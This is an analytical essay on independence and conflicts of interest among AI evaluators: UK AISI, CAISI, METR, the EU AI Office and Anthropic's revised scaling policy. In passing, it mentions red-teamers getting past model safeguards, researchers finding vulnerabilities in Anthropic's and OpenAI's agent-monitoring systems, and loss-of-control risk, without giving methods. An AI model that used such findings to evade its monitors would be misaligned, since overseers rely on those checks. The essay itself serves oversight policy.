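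The testers therefore share a department with officials whose job is to get civil servants to use AI. Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which exists largely to promote growth, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The same two departments oversee the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in domestic firms. Raconteur gives the example of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The department that houses UK AISI thus helps run a fund with an interest in a sister company of Google DeepMind.

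Before the move, ministers described the institute's work partly in terms of growth. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a member of Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that the institute worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". This could mean that safer AI will sell better, but growth is still an odd aim for a body whose most important finding might be that a company should not sell a product.

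Being close to the prime minister could also help. If UK AISI finds a fault in a model that a department is about to buy, it can now warn the officials in charge of AI adoption without going through another ministry. Narayan also attends cabinet. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was more worried about losing staff, and warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random.

The prime minister could move the institute so easily because it has no statutory basis. No law sets out its duties, entitles it to see a model or protects its freedom to publish if a minister wants to delay it. In October the government promised the institute an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but did not promise it a new legal status.

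Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose giving UK AISI another role, at the centre of a British AI testing industry. The government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would support common software tools and help set the requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and a separate body would certify those firms. The plan makes sense as industrial policy, and it would make the institute less dependent on early access to models. But the institute would then have an interest in the success of British testing firms, whose customers might include the developers it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen its mandate deliberately. They also advise it not to lead the public sector's deployment of AI, a role in which it would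 be testing its own projects.

### The American testing agreements and defence contracts

CAISI made its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release and to do joint research on the models' risks. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in May 2026 brought the number of companies to five, all of which also sell to the American military.

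| Company | First testing agreement | Defence business |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Contract worth up to $200 million, July 2025; the president ordered agencies to stop using its products in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Contract worth up to $200 million, June 2025; agreement on classified use, February 2026 |
| Google, with DeepMind | May 2026 | Contract worth up to $200 million, July 2025; also shares the cloud contract below |
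| Microsoft | May 2026 | Shares a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google and Oracle, December 2022 |
| xAI | May 2026 | Contract worth up to $200 million, July 2025 |

These sums are maximums, so the department may spend much less. Even $200 million is small compared with the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, but a military that plans operations around a model would find that model hard to replace, regardless of the contract's value.

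Civilian agencies have also bought the models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration arranged for federal agencies to use ChatGPT or Claude for a dollar and Google's Gemini for less. The companies earn little at these prices but gain many trained users. The same agency now works with CAISI to assess AI tools, so CAISI advises a buyer about products from companies whose models it also tests for security risks. These two roles are fairly compatible, since a buyer should want to know about faults.

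CAISI's role as an advocate fits less well with its role as a tester. The Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025 and told it to represent American interests abroad and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI is therefore supposed to look for dangers in American models and also help persuade other governments not to regulate them too heavily. UK AISI has no equivalent instruction. CAISI also assesses the AI of foreign adversaries, and readers of those assessments have to remember that the department publishing them wants American models to beat foreign ones.

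### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Buying a developer's AI does not always make a government lenient toward that developer. In early 2026 the Defense Department, an Anthropic customer, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that governments normally reserve for suppliers linked to hostile states. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, Anthropic's model, which suggests that it had come to rely heavily on the model. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the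 measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The department was objecting to Anthropic's restrictions. A military customer may want a model that refuses fewer requests than the public version, whereas a safety evaluator usually counts refusals of dangerous requests in a model's favour. If the Pentagon had any influence over CAISI's priorities, it might push for different tests from those the public would choose.

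There is no public sign that the quarrel changed CAISI's testing of Claude, which a different department carries out. But if CAISI had published a damaging report on Claude that March, many readers would have suspected a reprisal, and a favourable report might have looked like defiance of the president. CAISI's staff were not a party to the dispute, but they could have lost independence in appearance because of it, even if they kept their independence of mind.

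The US government has other ways to pressure Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, it blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By the autumn, British testers also had reason to worry about such restrictions.

### Britain's lost access in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos 5.1 model only to some American organisations. The company announced that it was working with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to the Greek site enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

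UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that his staff had not received the model. UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access". De Zoete stressed that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

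On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. It cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. This concern is reasonable when a model is good at breaking into computers. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the senior official said it reflected a policy for "every new frontier model".

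This is a little hard to reconcile with de Zoete's letter, since UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. The Americans may have already reviewed Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. On the record, the British government said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the White House and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

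On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The reversal followed lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The White House and the two companies again did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

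Narayan gave the first official account the next day, in a speech at Imperial College London. He said that UK AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He also described weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including at a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He said the talks were meant to "retain" access. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely.

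| Claim | Who made it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| No organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, as UK AISI's letter reported it | Yes |
| The White House asked for new models to be held back | Two sources to Politico, and a British official to Bloomberg | No |
| The White House reversed its request | The Telegraph | Not by the White House or the companies |
| UK AISI was testing the latest models in October | Narayan | Yes, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon |
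| UK AISI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI, in December | Yes |

The official statements do not show whether the reported request had ended. It concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named was Gemini, which Google makes. Asked about access, he said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he did not say that it had received Mythos 5.1.

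Later, on 1 December, UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra on a difficult simulated cyberattack, and said it would try other companies' models on the same test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute evidently had access to OpenAI's newer models again, but this does not establish whether it had access to Anthropic's restricted model.

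It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request. LBC presents the request as the cause, while Mint says only that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request". The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and UK AISI already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 when de Zoete wrote his letter.

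### Two permissions

UK AISI needs the developer's consent to test a model, and the episode suggests that it may also need the US government's. If the US government objected, most American developers would readily turn UK AISI down, because their own government buys their models and can restrict their export.

A short delay can seriously limit an evaluator's work. If an American review took up the last three weeks before a launch, UK AISI might not have time for a full round of testing, even if nobody refused it access to the model.

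Ministers also have to use diplomacy to regain access. A government that has just asked the White House for a favour might prefer its testers not to publish findings that embarrass an American company. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened, and UK AISI's December results were far from reassuring. Even so, this is a new conflict of interest, arising from Britain's relations with another state.

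Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He wants Britain to build more technology of its own, but that would not help UK AISI test Claude.

A legal right of access to models looks like the natural solution. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British AI safety. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, a new regulator to enforce the rules,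 and UK AISI to supply technical evidence.

A statute would help most with a developer that was reluctant to share a model but free to do so. If the White House had forbidden Anthropic to send a model abroad, a British law requiring the company to hand it over would have forced it to break one country's rules or the other's. The committee notes that the companies behind most of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could refuse to let a company sell an untested model in the UK, which would put pressure on a company that wanted British customers. That would have achieved nothing with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to British customers.

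The government has sought one narrower power through an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow. Commentators disagree about how far the power goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, written in late November while MPs were still debating the bill, describes a power to gather information after someone loses oversight or control of an AI agent. He reports that when an MP asked the minister for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. If Miller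 is right, the clause would help officials investigate an attack like the one on Hugging Face but would not give them access to a model before its release.

### What the European AI Office can demand

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, already has regulatory powers that UK AISI lacks. It supervises general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) under the European Union's AI Act. Companies' duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later.

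The EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through the developer's ordinary software interface or by other means, including access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

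A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €60 billion, the maximum would be €1.8 billion. UK AISI cannot penalise a developer for refusing.

These powers apply only to models that a company places on the European market, and a model offered only to American organisations is arguably not on that market. The EU might therefore have had no more right than the UK to see Mythos 5.1. The Act also doesn't let the Office routinely test every model before launch. And the power to demand a model is of little use without people who can test it, which is presumably one reason the Office pays METR for technical help.

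The law does not remove the state's other interests either. The Commission is trying to attract €200 billion of investment in AI, and the AI Office must promote innovation as well as supervise developers. The Office may hesitate to fine an American company while the Commission is negotiating over trade with the American government. However, it has published duties that others can hold it to, and a court can review its decisions.

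Critics of regulation worry more about delay. Smith blames regulatory friction, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. But Britain has no law on frontier AI, so something else must explain its 7 per cent, and the same cause may account for much of the EU figure. The four-point gap is at best a rough guide to how many releases were delayed or withheld because of the EU's additional rules.

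### What voluntary testing achieves

The best argument for the voluntary system is its speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Britain announced UK AISI in November 2023, and the institute published its first test results about six months later. If Britain had waited for a statute, its testers would have missed several generations of models, and Parliament would have drafted rules for a technology that hardly anyone in government had examined.

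Voluntary testing has also helped bring expertise into government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, and evaluators in several countries use its testing software. Researchers may join partly because the job lets them examine models that few others can see. An inspectorate that spent most of its time on documents and legal notices might find it harder to recruit.

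Government testing also helps developers fix flaws before the public encounters them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. OpenAI says that within one business day it fixed the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. In CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, Narayan described the aim as working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

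The argument is persuasive for faults that a developer wants to fix anyway. Nobody at OpenAI benefits if criminals can hijack its agent, so the company and the government agree that the fault should be fixed. They may not agree when the remedy is a three-month delay or a decision not to release the model. The count of repaired faults also does not cover models that a company chose not to submit.

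The two approaches could be combined. A government could keep UK AISI as a technical partner and give another body the power to compel access, as the Commons committee proposes, though companies might then be more guarded with the institute, knowing that its evidence could reach the regulator. For now UK AISI does not want powers of compulsion. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of Narayan's speech, states that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". If a developer and the institute disagree about whether a fault is serious enough to delay a launch, the developer decides.

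## People who move between companies and evaluators

Many people who know how to build frontier models learned at the companies that build them, and evaluators and these companies hire from each other. A tester who used to work at a developer may still own shares in it, and another may hope for a job at the company she is testing. Many testers also have friends at the developers and share their assumptions about AI.

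Selling the shares completely removes the conflict they create. Recusal (stepping aside from a particular case) and a waiting period between jobs help with some other conflicts, but they do little about shared assumptions.

| Source of the problem | Selling shares | Recusal | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a former employer | Cures it | Works for tests of that company, less well for tests of its rivals | No help while the tester keeps the shares |
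| Hope of a job at a developer | No help | Works once the tester is talking to a particular company | Weakens the motive, but may put off recruits |
| Spouse or close friend at a developer | Helps only with the family's own shares | Works | Little help |
| Assumptions shared with developers' staff | No help | No help if colleagues share them | Little help |

### A small labour market

UK AISI's roughly 100 employees came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, used to work on governance at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, did safety research at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind.

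Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre from which METR grew, had both worked at OpenAI. When METR's staff tested GPT-4 before its release, they were therefore evaluating a model from their founder's former employer. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving the government in 2025.

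These moves show how few people both understand frontier models and want to test them for a living. They are not evidence that anyone did a job badly.

METR says it has to compete with developers for staff because its reviewers need to understand how companies train models and design safeguards. It advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but these exclude shares, which at a fast-growing company may be worth far more than the salary.

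### Shares in a former employer

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the institute, a choice he called "expensive". The Indian Express put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion in early 2023 and said it could soon reach $900 billion. That would be about a 225-fold increase, though each share would have gained less if the company had issued new ones in between.

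An engineer who leaves a developer may not be able to sell her shares easily, because private companies usually restrict who can buy them and when. She may have to wait for the company to organise a sale, which makes her dependent on the company as well as giving her a stake in it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's leaving agreements let it cancel the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. OpenAI said it had never done so, and it dropped the terms. A tester bound by such an agreement could have lost her equity for publishing an honest but critical report.

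Apollo Research requires anyone with a financial interest in a company to recuse themselves from tests of that company. But a tester with OpenAI shares also has an interest in how Claude, a competitor's model, performs, and a small evaluator has too few staff to recuse people from every test in which they have an interest. METR, for example, lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders. If five of them had to stay out of any work on Anthropic, they might include the only person who understood a particular safeguard.

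Pension savings are a much smaller problem. Suppose a tester has $200,000 in an index fund with 5 per cent of its money in Amazon. If a bad report on Claude cost Amazon $9.4 billion, as in the earlier example of a delayed launch, she would lose about $34. A rule against all indirect holdings would exclude most people with a pension and achieve very little.

### Hopes of a job

UK AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. According to The Indian Express, many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". When they leave, the companies they test are among their most likely next employers.

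Career hopes don't obviously make a tester lenient. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI and published their findings in October. Companies want to hire people who can find such faults, but they may be less keen on someone who publishes them on launch day. Career hopes, like Anna's shares, are therefore more likely to affect what a tester publishes than how hard she looks for faults.

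Recusal works once a tester is talking to a particular company about a job. Before that, the tester has nothing definite to declare, since almost anyone in the field might apply to Anthropic one day. Making testers wait before they join a company they recently tested would make the prospect of a job there more distant. But UK AISI tests most of the leading developers, so this rule would keep its staff out of much of the industry during the waiting period, and some good candidates would probably turn down jobs at UK AISI as a result.

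### Friends and shared assumptions

A tester can declare a marriage more easily than a friendship. Transformer, a news site that covers the AI industry, has had to decide which of its reporters' relationships to disclose. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly, and requires disclosure when the reporter writes about that company's competitors. Transformer does not disclose friendships, which seems practical because a full list of a reporter's friends in the industry would be long, intrusive and soon out of date.

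Friendships can also help evaluators. A tester who knows an engineer at OpenAI may learn which question to ask. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving says in its conflict policy that its staff's connections can give them useful context while creating conflicts of interest.

Evaluators also get to know a company's staff through the work itself. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a small METR team discussing confidential material with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. The review began on 6 March, and METR sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. Seven weeks is long enough for evaluators to start liking the people they work with, though METR still concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

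The same review offers some evidence on shared assumptions, because the reviewers' closeness to the industry did not stop them from noticing weaknesses that Anthropic's own staff had missed or accepted. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The most important question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see", and the lowest available probability was "<50%". Five people initially gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages. METR said that both the wording and the follow-ups could push answers towards low risk, although it had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on these five.

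An assumption is harder to notice when evaluators and developers both hold it. METR states in its account of its mission that AI systems will probably be able to do most of what humans can do, and that humanity could lose control of them. Many people at the leading developers believe this too. They may be right, but an evaluator staffed by people who believe it will naturally spend its time on loss of control, whereas someone who had spent a career in consumer protection might start with fraud. Hiring people from other fields might change this focus, but recusing one METR researcher in favour of another would not.

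### What the rules require

METR's conflict-of-interest policy turns on whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

A large shareholding in the company under review would clearly fail that test, while a few dollars in an index fund would pass. A tester's marriage to the head of the developer's safety team would probably fail too. An old friendship with one of the developer's engineers is harder to judge, and the answer might depend on whether that engineer's work was under review.

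METR has committed to disclose unmitigated conflicts of interest. If it resolves a conflict by recusing a researcher from a review, that commitment does not require it to tell readers. This protects the researcher's privacy, but outsiders cannot see how often such conflicts arise.

METR's recent reports prominently disclose its ties to companies. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a "note on independence" that covers the non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's right to approve the text. In the review of Anthropic's report, METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication, although Anthropic neither did so nor redacted anything. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions.

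These disclosures concern METR as an organisation. The review's account of its process does not mention whether any reviewer owned Anthropic shares. Under METR's policy, that should mean there was no unresolved conflict to report, but only readers who know the policy can infer this. If no reviewer had a financial interest in Anthropic, it would be clearer to state that in the review.

Government testers work under older and more general rules. A federal criminal law bars officials, including CAISI's employees, from taking part in a matter that would affect their own financial interests. It also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child and any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job. Regulations exempt diversified funds and small holdings in listed companies, and an agency can grant a waiver. Separate ethics rules generally keep officials out of a matter involving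 an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency authorises them to take part.

UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so the Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare any shareholdings, their own or their close family's, that they could use their position to benefit. They must follow any instructions to keep, sell or manage those shares. They may also need permission to take an outside job after leaving.

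The rules in both countries work best for conflicts involving money or known employers. The American rules for officials who leave government mostly restrict what they may say to the government on a new employer's behalf, so a CAISI tester could usually join a developer immediately.

### Rishi Sunak and Anthropic

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak announced the creation of UK AISI in 2023. After leaving office, he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. The possible conflict concerns the knowledge and contacts he has as a former head of government, since he did not run the institute's evaluations.

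The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted former ministers' jobs, concluded in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job at Anthropic as a reward for his actions in office. Its reasons were that he had met the company only once as prime minister, at a round table in May 2023 that included Dario Amodei, and that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic.

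The committee was more concerned about influence, because governments were arguing over how to regulate AI and Anthropic had an interest in British policy. It thought that any contact Sunak initiated with the government on Anthropic's behalf would inevitably look like lobbying.

Rishi Sunak's role at Anthropic came with five conditions. He could not use privileged information from his time in office. He could not lobby the government for Anthropic or use his contacts to the company's advantage. He also could not initiate engagement with the government on Anthropic's behalf, or advise the company on bids or contracts relating to the government's work. His advice had to stay within strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister. Sunak said he would give his pay to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up. That reduces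 his financial interest, though he could still care about the company's success.

The condition on privileged information has no time limit. The others ran for two years from the day Sunak left office, which was 14 months before the committee's letter, so they expired around July 2026. As an MP, he was also subject to Parliament's ban on paid lobbying.

The conditions did not require Sunak to mention his role at Anthropic when speaking publicly about AI. In the article about UK AISI that The Indian Express republished in 2026, he says "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". The article introduces him as the former prime minister who created the institute and does not mention his job at Anthropic. The remark does not flatter Anthropic, but readers might still have wanted to know that he works there.

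### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. In 2026 he took a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. Like Sunak, he was not running evaluations, and ARIA is separate from UK AISI. But Clifford would hold both posts at once, whereas Sunak had left office more than a year before his own appointment.

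Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to AI minister Kanishka Narayan on 4 September. She described Clifford's new job as "a global lobbying role" in the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She saw a "clear conflict of interest" because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI.

Onwurah asked how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence, and what assessment of the conflict had been made before Clifford was allowed to remain chair. She also asked what would prevent him from sharing, even unintentionally, commercially valuable information obtained through ARIA. Finally, she asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal and would require a change of role. She asked for an answer by 18 September and said she intended to publish it with her letter.

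Clifford could leave the room when ARIA discussed a grant to an Anthropic partner, but a chair also helps set an agency's priorities, and a decision to spend more on AI and less on something else might affect Anthropic without naming it. Recusal also could not make him forget an unpublished research proposal he had already read. Recusal works well when the conflict is confined to a few decisions, so it would work better for a tester with shares in one developer than for the chair of an agency that funds AI research across many fields.

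### The cost of a ban

Barring former company staff from evaluation would be a simple way to prevent most of these conflicts. Defenders of the current arrangements reply that this would exclude most of the people able to do the work.

That claim is probably too strong for testing a finished model. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. According to The Indian Express, his team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Adam Beaumont, who served as the institute's interim director, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists recent hires that include researchers from leading PhD programmes and contractors who had already worked on its infrastructure.

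The argument is stronger for reviewing a company's internal safety claims. UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models. Someone who has helped train one may know which records should exist, or that a safeguard engineers call routine is easy to switch off. A ban would deprive evaluators of that knowledge, which developers would still have.

Banning testers from later joining developers could do even more harm. A 25-year-old researcher might accept a few years of lower pay at UK AISI, but not being shut out of most later jobs in the field. If the institute could recruit only people no developer wanted to hire, its staff would have fewer conflicts of interest but would probably miss more faults.

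## Companies that write the standards and tools used to judge them

A tester with no employment or financial ties to a developer can still give the public a misleading answer if the developer decided what counts as dangerous. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through 80 per cent of the steps in making a poison. A tester who measured 70 per cent would correctly report that the model is below the threshold, but the same result would be above it if the company had set the threshold at 60 per cent.

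This tester would break none of the accountants' or inspectors' rules, because those rules concern her judgement and her ties to the company. A company's influence over the standard is also easy to overlook, because it can openly publish a lenient threshold as policy, whereas an evaluator who softens a finding may leave evidence such as an earlier draft or an annoyed colleague.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

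Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI analysis by Williams and Freund.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made large changes.

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
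|---|---|---|
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| What Anthropic owes once a model crosses it | A case showing that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Work towards its own published safety goals, and an externally reviewed risk report |
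| If safeguards are not ready | An implied promise to pause, with an escape clause | No implied promise to pause |
| Security against theft by hostile states | A commitment for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |

The timing of the first change, in which Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only the harder one above it, looks awkward. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

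That sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company had already published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, partly because it no longer wanted to rely on those judgements alone. But the log lists other changes of this sort. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first put one of its security standards into force, it narrowed the range of malicious insiders that the standard had to stop.

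Some revisions have made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has been able to order an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust had not used this power for the August report, although METR reviewed parts of it.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that a more capable model was available by the time they ended. Some safeguards planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argued that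 if the company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive duties or even a pause. They disliked the revision at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. thezvi, however, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

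Whatever the merits of the change, Anthropic could make it without the agreement of any outside body. It also sets its own safety goals and decides when it has met them. One goal was an internal method of getting round its biological-weapons safeguards that did at least as well as hundreds of outside participants in its "bug bounty", which pays people for finding weaknesses. Anthropic marked this goal as complete in October 2026, ahead of schedule. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a comparison with real bounty results, which is better than a bare assertion, but the company ran the comparison itself. Williams and Freund call this kind of arrangement "grading its own homework".

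### Applying the new threshold

The new threshold was ambiguous, and Anthropic soon had to clarify it. "Two years of progress in one" could mean that researchers got twice as much done or that AI itself improved twice as fast. In April, Anthropic said it meant the second, which is a much higher bar because doubling the work does not necessarily double the progress. A later version of the policy gives the example of a normal year that brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so a year at double speed would have to achieve roughly that.

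The July 2026 version also excludes speed-ups that come from extra staff or computing. Someone therefore has to estimate both how fast AI is improving and how much of the speed-up AI itself caused.

METR attempted this inside Anthropic in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. An honest evaluator could use those figures to argue either that Anthropic had crossed the threshold or that it had not. If the pace of progress has doubled but AI caused only most of the increase, AI's contribution might fall slightly short of the threshold. METR's comparison period also differs from the 2018–2024 period named in the February policy. Ajeya Cotra,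 a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' report, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Readers cannot easily settle the matter themselves. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves Anthropic in control of most of it, as well as the threshold and the official decision about whether Anthropic has crossed it.

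On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

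This gives some support to Williams and Freund's point about incentives. Once crossing a line no longer implied a pause, Anthropic was willing to say that it had crossed one. METR's findings and the legal risk of misleading investors may also have contributed to the admission, but it had milder consequences for the company than it would have had under the old policy.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

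In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, for a version of its framework that predates the February revision. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

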